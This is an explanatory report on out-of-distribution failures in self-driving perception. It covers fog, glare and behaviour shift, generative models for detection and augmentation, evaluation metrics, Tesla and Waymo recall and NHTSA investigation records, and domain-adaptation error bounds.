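# Failure of self-driving perception outside its training data, and whether generative models help

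## Perception networks, distribution shift and generative models

A self-driving car senses the road with cameras, radar and, in many designs, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In a step called perception, deep neural networks turn the raw signals into a description the rest of the software can use, such as a label for every pixel of an image or a box around every vehicle and pedestrian. These perception networks learn from large collections of labelled examples and work best on inputs that resemble those examples, which are called in-distribution. Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and a perception network can fail on them without any sign of trouble in its output.

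Generative models are one proposed remedy. A generative model learns the distribution of its training data, so it can produce new samples and, in some designs, compute the probability of a given input. Researchers have tried to use these models to detect inputs that depart from the training distribution, and to generate or repair data so that the perception network performs better on such inputs.

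### One camera frame on its way through the car

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Suppose a front camera records a city street with a parked van on the right and a cyclist ahead. At the sense stage, the frame is a grid of perhaps two million pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue.

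A segmentation network assigns every pixel to a class from a fixed list. Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street images taken by day in good weather, has 19 evaluation classes, including road, sidewalk, person, car and bicycle. For each pixel, the network computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The network then assigns the pixel to the class with the largest number. A detection network instead returns boxes, each with a class and a confidence value. Other software combines these results with lidar and radar data and tracks each object from frame to frame.

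The software next predicts where the cyclist will be over the following seconds. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and low-level controllers convert the plan into steering and braking. If the perception network misses the cyclist, the software cannot predict the cyclist's movement, and the planner treats the lane as free. Not every perception error has such consequences. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an unfamiliar road sign that requires a stop. The car may drive on if the network fails to recognise the sign, but there is no hazard if the network confuses it with a different sign that also requires a stop.

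Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading the softmax scores as probabilities that the labels are correct. The scores rest on a "closed world" assumption that every object belongs to one of the listed classes. A pixel on an object outside the list still receives one of the 19 labels, possibly with a high score.

*Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) also describes end-to-end systems, which map sensor inputs directly to control outputs instead of keeping the stages separate. Other systems build perception on a vision foundation model, a large image network pretrained on very broad data and reused for many tasks. Both kinds of system still depend on what their training data contained.

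### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for a sensor input and y for its correct label, for instance the true class of each pixel. The training data are a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y), which says how often each combination of input and label occurs. It factors into two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The input distribution, p(x), describes how common different inputs are. The conditional distribution, p(y | x), describes which labels are likely to be correct for a given input. A domain shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution encountered in use.

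In **covariate shift**, familiar things look different, so p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Fog is the standard road example. A car in fog keeps its label, but its pixel values are unlike those of a car in sunshine. Darkness, rain and a different camera have similar effects. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, treat such shifts as mostly global because they alter the whole image at once.

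**Semantic shift** is the appearance of kinds of object that have no class in the training data, such as a sofa lying on the lane. The road, the sky and the other cars may all be in-distribution, with only one patch of the image outside it. Schmidt and colleagues therefore look for semantic shift pixel by pixel, while for covariate shift they give each image a single score. New kinds of object also enter traffic over the years. Abrecht and colleagues point to electric scooters, which many detection datasets lack and whose riders a network would generally classify as pedestrians.

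Changed conditions and unfamiliar objects call for different responses. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) gives the example of a network trained on sunny weather, which should still recognise a car in snow but should reject a deer, for which it has no class, instead of forcing it into a known one. A self-driving car would be useless if it stopped for every change in the light, but dangerous if it labelled a sofa "road".

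**Behaviour shift** is a change in what road users do or how a traffic situation unfolds, rather than in how things look. For example, a police officer at a junction waves traffic through a red light. The network may have classes for people and traffic lights, and may label every pixel correctly, but its training data lacked examples of a gesture overriding the signal. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) places such cases at the scenario level, the highest in its classification, where they can be recognised only over a sequence of frames. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) lists a person breaking a traffic rule as one example at that level. The failure then tends to occur in prediction and planning, even when perception is correct.

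Whether a case counts as a shift depends on the training data, not on how strange it seems to a person. Schmidt and colleagues note that an earlier catalogue of difficult cases listed the traffic jam as an anomaly, although the automated motorway systems sold by BMW and Daimler operate only in jams. They define a corner case as one for which p(x, y) is close to zero under the training data. A case therefore stops being a corner case when developers add enough similar examples to that data.

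Papers use the terms for distribution shift differently. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses "covariate shift" and "domain shift" as synonyms. Hodge and colleagues count both new classes and changes in the definition of an old class as semantic shift. Different types of shift can also occur together. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a driving system that encounters bad weather and new road signs at the same time.

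### When the evidence is not in the signal

A network can fail on a foggy image for two reasons. The pixel values may contain the information it needs in a form it has not learned to use, which is distribution shift. Or the camera may not have recorded that information, in which case retraining cannot recover it from that image.

The standard model of fog shows where one passes into the other. In the form used by Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a simulated dataset with graded fog, the brightness I of a pixel is

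I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance to the surface and β the density of the fog. The factor t is the share of the light that gets through. Visibility is the distance at which t has fallen to 5%, which *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) derives as about 3/β. Officially, fog begins when visibility drops below one kilometre. The densest fog in *FogDrive* has β = 0.06 per metre and so a visibility of 50 metres.

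Take a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a pale wall, and a camera that stores brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255. (For simplicity, let the steps be proportional to light.) In clear air the coat has brightness 40 and the wall 140. Let the fog have brightness 200. With β = 0.06 the formula gives:

| Distance | Share of light transmitted | Coat | Wall | Difference as stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
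| Clear air | 100% | 40 | 140 | 100 |
| 50 m | 5% | 192 | 197 | 5 |
| 100 m | 0.25% | 199.6 | 199.9 | 0 |

At 50 metres the pedestrian is a faint outline, five grey levels darker than the wall. A network trained only on clear images may well miss the pedestrian, and training on foggy images may teach it to use the outline. At 100 metres the camera stores 200 for both surfaces, so the image is the same whether or not the pedestrian is there. p(y | x) then no longer singles out one answer, and any network can at best guess from context how often pedestrians stand in such places. Real sensors add noise, so the change from detectable to undetectable is gradual, and the outline may disappear well before 100 metres.

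Glare destroys information at the bright end of the scale, because each pixel has a maximum value and light beyond it isn't recorded. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani, 2024) lists the usual causes as the sun, oncoming headlights, and reflections from snow or ice. According to *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), good automotive cameras have a dynamic range of 120 decibels, which means the brightest light they can register is about a million times as intense as the dimmest. Reflections on a sunny day can still saturate the image.

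Fog affects each sensor differently. Lidar light has to cross the fog twice, so its returns weaken as exp(−2βd). In the densest *FogDrive* setting, a return from 50 metres arrives with 0.25% of its clear-air strength, and scattering from nearby droplets can mask it and produce a false point close to the car. The waves of a 77 GHz automotive radar are about 4 millimetres long, far larger than fog droplets of 0.001 to 0.04 millimetres, so they pass through almost unaffected. Panwar and colleagues therefore left the radar data in their foggy scenes unchanged. A pedestrian the camera can no longer see may still return a radar echo, though radar gives a much coarser picture.

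For real images, where nobody knows β or the clear-air brightness, human labelling can roughly separate errors that more training could remove from errors that it could not. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, collected 4,006 street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and drove the same routes again in clear daytime weather. Annotators first labelled each bad-weather image alone, leaving blank any pixel they could not label with certainty. They then used the clear image of the same place and the surrounding video to fill in or correct what they could. Sakaridis and colleagues classify pixels whose label changed between the two rounds as invalid regions, where even a person cannot make out the content. The test is imperfect because a network may detect differences of a few brightness steps that people cannot see, and annotators told to be conservative will leave some readable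 pixels blank.

Even in perfect weather, a camera cannot see a child behind a parked van. Schmidt and colleagues call such situations observability cases and note that the missing information must come from earlier frames or from prior knowledge, such as a rule to drive slowly past parked cars. In dense fog, it must come from these sources or from other sensors. A model that "cleans" the image cannot supply it. The model can strengthen an object's faint outline at 50 metres, but at 100 metres, where the fog hides the object, it can only fill in what its training data make likely, which may be an empty road.

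### Operational design domain and fallback

The operational design domain (ODD) of a driving system is the set of conditions in which it is meant to operate, and developers design systems only for limited conditions. The definition in the industry standard SAE J3016, which Abrecht and colleagues reproduce, covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic and road. A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one city, by day and night, except in heavy fog.

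The ODD is easily confused with the training distribution. People define the ODD in words such as "rain" or "motorway", whereas the training distribution is a distribution over pixels and laser points. An ageing camera lens changes the pixels but not the ODD. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it but is OOD for the network, which may not have learned the sign from the few training images that include it. The network also gets wrong some signs that the data cover adequately, because of how developers set up the training. An input inside the ODD can therefore still be OOD, and the network can get an input wrong even when it is in-distribution.

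A monitor runs beside the perception network and raises an alarm when the network's output should not be trusted. The fallback is the vehicle's response to the alarm, which may be to slow down, stop, hand over to a driver or refuse the route. Hodge and colleagues stress that a detector of OOD inputs affects the design of the whole system, because something has to receive the alarm and act on it in time. The choice of fallback matters as much as the alarm. A handover takes time and requires a driver who is ready. A sudden stop on a motorway is hazardous, so false alarms can create danger.

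### Four families of generative model

Generative models fit a probability distribution to a finite set of examples. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that it depends on the type of model whether one can then compute the density of a given image, which measures how probable the model makes images like it. Detecting out-of-distribution inputs seems to require this density, but producing training images requires only good samples.

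**Variational autoencoders** (VAEs) consist of two networks. An encoder compresses an image x into a short code z, or more exactly into a bell-shaped distribution over codes, and a decoder turns codes back into images. To generate a new image, one draws a random code from a fixed simple distribution p(z) and decodes it. The exact density would require a sum over all possible codes, which is out of reach, so training raises a lower bound on it. In the notation of Chen (2026), in *How Generative Models Generate*, with q(z | x) for the encoder, the bound is

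log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second penalises codes that deviate from p(z), because the model generates new images from codes sampled from p(z). A VAE thus gives samples and a bound on the density. Many detectors use the reconstruction error instead, which is simpler. If the decoder reconstructs an image badly, the image was presumably unlike the training data.

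**Generative adversarial networks** (GANs) train two networks against each other, usually in alternation. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. The discriminator's output shows how to adjust the generator so that its images become harder to distinguish from real ones. After training, the generator works alone. A GAN doesn't compute the density of an image, so it gives only samples. It can also suffer from mode collapse, which *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) describes as the generator producing a limited variety of samples instead of the full range of the data. This is a problem when the goal is to generate images of rare road situations.

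**Normalizing flows** give both samples and an exact density. A flow is a chain of reversible steps f that deforms a simple distribution, usually a bell curve in many dimensions, into the distribution of the data. Since every step can run backwards, one can take an image x, compute the point z it came from, look up the density there and correct for the stretching along the way:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J|, with z = f⁻¹(x)

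Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the backward map, and its determinant measures how that map changes volumes. In one dimension, for example, if f doubles every number, the data spread over twice the width, so the density must be half as high. At x = 0 it falls from 0.40 on the original bell curve to about 0.20. Every layer must be reversible and have a determinant that is quick to compute, which restricts the design of the network.

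**Diffusion models** learn to remove noise. Start with a clean image x_0 and mix in a little Gaussian noise, then a little more, over many steps. At step t the previous image is multiplied by √b_t, with b_t slightly below one, and fresh noise of strength √(1 − b_t) is added. Because a sum of independent Gaussian noises is again Gaussian noise, the steps collapse into a single formula, a derivation that *Diffusion Models* (2025) carries out in full:

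x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e

Here e is standard Gaussian noise, and a_t is the product of the factors b up to step t, so it falls from nearly one to nearly zero. When a_t is 0.25, for example, the noisy image is 0.5 times the original plus about 0.87 times noise. The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict e. *Score-based Denoising Diffusion with Non-Isotropic Gaussian Noise Models* (2022) shows that a good prediction can be used to solve the formula for x_0, which gives an estimate of the clean image. Generation starts with pure noise and works backwards, removing a little of the predicted noise at each step.

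*Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that diffusion models tend to do better than flows on high-dimensional data such as images, but need many steps per sample and give no closed-form density. To score a given image, researchers must therefore use bounds on the density, numerical approximations of it, or the size of the denoising error.

In driving these models have three uses:

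- **Scoring inputs.** The model assigns an image, or each pixel, an anomaly score, which is meant to be higher the less the input resembles the training data. The score may be a low density, a large reconstruction error or some similar quantity.
- **Making training data.** Developers add generated images or scenes to the real ones, a practice known as generative augmentation. A night version of a daytime street can keep the labels of the original if the generator leaves every object in place. Driving world models extend generation to video or sensor data that respond to chosen actions.
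- **Repairing inputs.** The model turns a degraded image into one that looks clean before perception receives it. This is restoration.

### How researchers score the results

Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how well a perception network labels pixels. Each class's score is the number of pixels assigned to it in both the network's output and the correct labels, divided by the number assigned to it in either. The mIoU is the mean of these scores over all classes. Suppose an image has 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, and the network labels half of the pedestrian as road but makes no other mistake. The pedestrian class scores 5/10 = 0.50 and the road class 90/95 = 0.95, so the mIoU is 0.72. The share of correct pixels is 95%, which makes the error on the pedestrian much harder to notice.

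Object detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP). A box counts as correct if it matches a real object closely enough, commonly measured by overlap. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Suppose an image contains two pedestrians and the detector draws three boxes, which in order of falling confidence are correct, wrong and correct. Precision is 1/1 when the first pedestrian is found and 2/3 when the second is found. Average precision (AP) is the mean of these two values, 0.83, and mAP is the mean of AP over all classes. Benchmarks differ in the details of matching and averaging. Abrecht and colleagues object that such averages weight a distant car as heavily as one directly ahead.

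Anomaly detectors need other metrics because their output is a ranking. For example, a detector might give two anomalous images scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and four normal images scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Seven of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.875. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. AP is calculated as before. The ranking begins anomalous, normal, anomalous, so the AP is 0.83. FPR95, for which lower is better, is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies. With only two anomalies, the threshold must catch both, so it is 0.4. One of the four normal images scores above it, so the FPR95 is 25%.

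All of this took the anomaly as the positive case. Some papers do the opposite and count the normal images as positives, and the same six scores then yield different results:

| Measure | Anomaly as positive | Normal case as positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| AP | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| FPR95 | 25% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, FPR95 is the share of anomalies the detector misses when it accepts at least 95% of normal images. In the left-hand column, it is the share of normal images the detector wrongly flags as anomalies. The difference in AP can be much larger in practice, because AP also depends on how many positives the test contains. Schmidt and colleagues averaged the pixel uncertainties of a segmentation network called Prior2Former to tell Indian street scenes from Cityscapes images. AP was 92% with the unfamiliar scenes as positives and 27% with the familiar ones. The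 detector's AUROC was 70%, and its FPR95 was 94%.

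## What recalls and crash investigations show

In the United States, much of the public record of such failures comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. In a defect investigation, NHTSA's engineers examine crashes and demand data from the manufacturer. In a recall, the manufacturer writes a report describing the defect and its remedy, and NHTSA publishes it. The remedy for a driving system is often a software update, so recalled cars may stay in service.

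Most of the recent documents concern two companies. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system whose user must watch the road and take over when necessary. Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. In some of their incidents, the sensors probably did not capture the information the car needed. In others, the information was available but the software did not recognise the scene, or it recognised the hazard and responded wrongly. The documents do not always make clear which of these happened.

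### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in which Tesla's FSD was active in poor visibility. FSD perceives the road through cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", a monitor that should detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver, who serves as the fallback.

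By 18 March 2026, when the evaluation closed, the count had risen to nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, again with a late alert or none. In each of these additional crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

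A late alert is of little use at high speed. At 60 miles per hour, a car covers about 27 metres per second. If fog limits visibility to 50 metres, the car reaches a stationary obstacle less than two seconds after the obstacle becomes faintly visible. The monitor therefore has to respond to the fog itself, before an obstacle comes into view. In one respect this is easier than the perception network's task, because the monitor only has to detect that visibility has become poor, not find the car ahead.

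The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the monitor the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. This doesn't mean the update would have prevented those three, and it apparently would have made no difference in the other six.

NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a deeper stage of investigation that covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. The agency now doubts both the original monitor and Tesla's updated version, and it is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

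Of the crashes on record, these are the most likely to involve information the camera failed to capture, since glare can saturate the sensor and dense fog can hide an object's outline. But the published findings do not establish that this happened. In April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If so, the image sensor may have recorded usable light that a later processing step discarded. Some of the glare failures would then be software failures that better processing or training could fix.

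### Construction zones and police directions

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed parts of freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and last amended on 2 July, covers 3,871 vehicles and lists thirteen such events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closure.

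Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to its system wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning failure, in which a car may have detected the cones and crossed the line anyway to avoid something it ranked as more dangerous. The second is a failure of perception or scene understanding. Waymo's wording leaves open how many of the seven cars made each error. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, recalled that its trouble began near a merge where "the lanes were kind of all merging" (Washington Times, 2026), which is consistent with either error.

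The remedy was new software that improved the recognition of construction zones and ranked them higher against other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, without first having to confirm it. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the software by 29 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), Rivers uses Waymo's next recall documents to count eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Effective 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In an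 email quoted by Paoletto in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), the department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo issued a new recall, 26E086, for 4,488 vehicles, but still had no software remedy at the end of November.

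The department also cited an incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, where a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were carrying out a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to keep drivers behind it, which opens a gap where crews can clear debris or a crash. This is probably a case of behaviour shift, since the objects are familiar and only the manoeuvre is unusual. A video of the event cannot confirm this, because it shows what the car did but not what its software had inferred.

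Waymo filed another recall in November for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) briefly describes the collision that preceded it. The car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The officer's instruction was missing from the current camera frame but present in earlier ones. Retaining it is a task for tracking and planning. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

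NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* describes an older case. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that another vehicle was towing backwards and at an angle. The towing vehicle was going straight in a shared turn lane, while the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. Pickups are common in American driving datasets, but they seldom travel backwards and partly in the next lane. Detecting the truck was a separate problem from predicting where it would go.

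### Flood water and school buses

On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected potentially impassable water, slowed down and kept going. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

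This is the clearest example of a correct detection followed by a wrong response. A detector of unusual inputs would have helped little, because the car had already identified the hazard. It may still have been unable to measure the depth, because flood water hides the road. A driver who cannot judge the depth should stop, but the software had either no rule for stopping or one that was too weak.

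A similar failure involved school buses. Waymo's cars stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it designed the system to avoid delaying priority vehicles, including school buses. A car waiting for a bus could therefore compute that it was in the way and move on to clear the road. Perception had worked, but a rule that was sensible in other traffic overrode the duty to wait.

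Waymo completed its software remedy on 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy had worked. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo completed the remedy, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Generated images of buses or floods would not obviously correct either failure unless developers also used them to train or test the car's decisions.

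### Narrowing the operational design domain

Waymo first responded to the flood by restricting where and when its cars drive. On the day of the incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars out of more conditions with a raised risk of floods on faster roads. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. As of 11 May, the final remedy was still under development, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

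Waymo treated freeways the same way. It restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events in April, again after the Bay Area events in May, and a third time in November. The November halt went further than California's order and covered all five areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

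Such a restriction works without any improvement in the perception network. It needs only an outside source that indicates where the dangerous condition is likely, such as a weather forecast, a map of low-lying roads or a schedule of closures. It is therefore weak against unscheduled events. The operator can keep cars away from a planned construction zone, but it cannot know in advance where the police will start a traffic break, and can avoid such breaks only by keeping its cars off all freeways. The restriction reduces service, but a company that owns its whole fleet can decide within hours to accept that loss.

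Tesla is in a different position, because its customers decide when to use FSD. In a letter dated 2 July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*), NHTSA asks Tesla whether a series of the company's public statements are accurate, including a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has no reason to switch FSD off when fog appears, and so depends on the monitor's warning. NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene.

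### Gaps in the record

None of these documents shows what happened inside a network. The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left empty for the flood and the construction zones and filled with "NR" for the towed pickup. Any cause it gives elsewhere in the form is no more specific than "failing to recognize the construction zone". That wording could describe a network trained on few examples of such cones, a network trained on thousands that still erred, or a correct output that later software ignored. Only the first of these is distribution shift. An investigator would need the sensor recordings, the network's output for each frame and a description of the training data to tell them apart.

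NHTSA's July letter asks Tesla for much of this, with a deadline of 12 August 2026. The agency wants crash videos and the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks about two versions of a component called Vision Failsafe, for which it requests:

- the number of training, validation and test examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust
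- the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases
- the thresholds, and any changes to them

The questions about training examples matter because a monitor that learns from data can also encounter conditions its data do not cover. The questions about thresholds matter because a lower threshold catches more cases of poor visibility but also makes the car warn or brake unnecessarily. NHTSA asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking and whether this made the system miss more real cases. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

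The record also does not show how often the cars met these conditions. Nine crashes could be many or few, depending on how many miles drivers covered with FSD active in fog, glare or dust. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not separate foggy miles from clear ones. Calculating a failure rate for construction zones would require the number of times a Waymo car approached a closed lane or ramp, which the recall report does not give.

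A growing number of recalls is no better as a measure, because a larger fleet will meet more rare situations even if each car drives as well as before. Waymo's recall of June 2024, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), covered 672 vehicles. The next, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered 1,212, and those of November 2026 covered 4,488, almost seven times as many as in June 2024.

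The events are not independent either. The thirteen construction-zone entries fell on only three dates, and on two of those dates several cars made the same kind of error. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat a mistake until somebody intervenes, whereas human drivers approaching a confusing closure each make their own decision. The thirteen events may therefore provide little more statistical evidence than three independent events would.

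Unreported events are the hardest gap to assess. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labels prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The investigation also counts only crashes, so it misses perception failures where the driver notices the fog, takes over and brakes in time. Robotaxi failures may instead be overrepresented, because a driverless car among construction workers attracts attention. The attempt to pass the police on Highway 280, for example, became widely known through another driver's video.

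### Crash rates for driverless fleets

Unlike recall counts, crash rates account for miles driven. The most recent published figures for Waymo are the company's own comparisons with human drivers. Rivers cites Waymo's claim, published in September 2026, of 95% fewer serious crashes. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports earlier figures of 80% fewer crashes that cause injury and 91% fewer that cause serious injury.

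Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to Government Technology. This is enough to compare rates of injury crashes, which are fairly common, but not deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet only as safe as the average driver would be expected to have just one or two deaths over that distance.

A low average is compatible with serious weakness in rare conditions. Suppose a fleet has one tenth of the human crash rate on 99% of its miles and three times the human rate on the remaining 1%, which it drives in conditions its training data hardly covered:

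| Conditions | Share of miles | Crash rate (human = 1) | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99% | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| Unfamiliar | 1% | 3.0 | 0.030 |
| All | 100% | | 0.129 |

The fleet could truthfully report 87% fewer crashes than human drivers, even though almost a quarter of its crashes would come from 1% of its miles. In the conditions on those miles, a passenger would be safer with a human driver.

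Crash rates also omit failures that end without contact. Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane incidents of October and November, so they did not change its crash rate, even though they led a regulator to close the state's freeways to its cars. Restrictions on the operational design domain also affect the rate, since a robotaxi parked during a storm adds neither crashes nor miles. This is good for safety, but the rate then covers only the conditions in which the company chose to drive, so a fair human benchmark has to come from similar roads, hours and weather.

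## What theory says about failure and about detecting it

Crash reports and recalls seldom show whether distribution shift caused a failure. Theorists instead start with explicit assumptions about the data and the network, then derive how large the error can become in new conditions, how confident a network can be when it is wrong, and whether a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs without having seen any. Their results explain why some failures happen and why detectors miss some unfamiliar inputs, but do not give the failure rate of any particular car.

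### A bound on the error in fog

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier that learns in a source domain and then works in a target domain. Let the source be street images in clear weather and the target street images in fog. Their theorem covers questions with two possible answers, such as whether a pixel belongs to a vehicle, and the error ε is the share of wrong answers. It assumes that the images from each domain are independent samples. Let H be the set of all networks that one architecture can produce with different weights. Then every network h in H satisfies

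ε_fog(h) ≤ ε_clear(h) + ½d + λ

The term ε_clear(h) is the network's error in clear weather, which developers can measure on an ordinary test set. The divergence d describes how differently the networks in H can behave on clear and foggy images. Any two networks disagree at some rate on clear images and at some rate on foggy ones. The largest gap between these two rates, over all pairs of networks, is ½d, so ½d lies between 0 and 1. The term λ is the smallest total error, clear plus foggy, that any single network in H can achieve. If fog hides some cars completely, no network can label their pixels reliably, so λ is above zero.

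To prove the bound, let h* be the network that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a foggy pixel, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The error of h in fog is therefore at most the error of h* in fog plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in clear weather by at most ½d. In clear weather they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their clear-weather errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

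Suppose h has an error rate of 2% in clear weather, ½d is 10%, and the best joint network has error rates of 1% in clear weather and 3% in fog. Then the error rate of h in fog is at most 2 + 10 + (1 + 3) = 16%.

For a real perception network, ½d is probably close to 100%. A large architecture can usually learn to tell foggy images from clear ones, so it can also produce two networks that agree in clear weather and give opposite answers in fog. If the fog classifier is right 99% of the time in both domains, these two networks disagree on 1% of clear images and 99% of foggy ones, so ½d is at least 98%. With a clear-weather error of 2%, the bound reaches 100% even without λ. The bound is then correct but useless, because no error rate can exceed 100% and the limit is much the same for a network that works well in fog as for one that fails.

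The terms are also hard to measure. Ben-David and colleagues note that computing the exact divergence is intractable for most reasonable classes of classifier, so in practice they approximate it by training a classifier to separate the two domains. Estimating d from m unlabelled images per domain adds another term to the bound:

4 · √[(2V · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

Here V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its networks can label in every possible way, and 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds. If V is 10 million, which is plausible for a network with millions of weights, this term is still about 68, or 6,800%, with a million images from each domain. Successive frames from one drive through a fog bank are also not independent, so they count for much less than the same number of independent images.

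*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that quantifying λ usually takes some labelled target data, but a developer who has labelled foggy images can measure the network's error on them directly. According to *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), λ is zero if both domains follow the same labelling function and H contains it. Pure covariate shift meets the first condition as long as the image determines the label, but nothing guarantees that H contains the labelling function.

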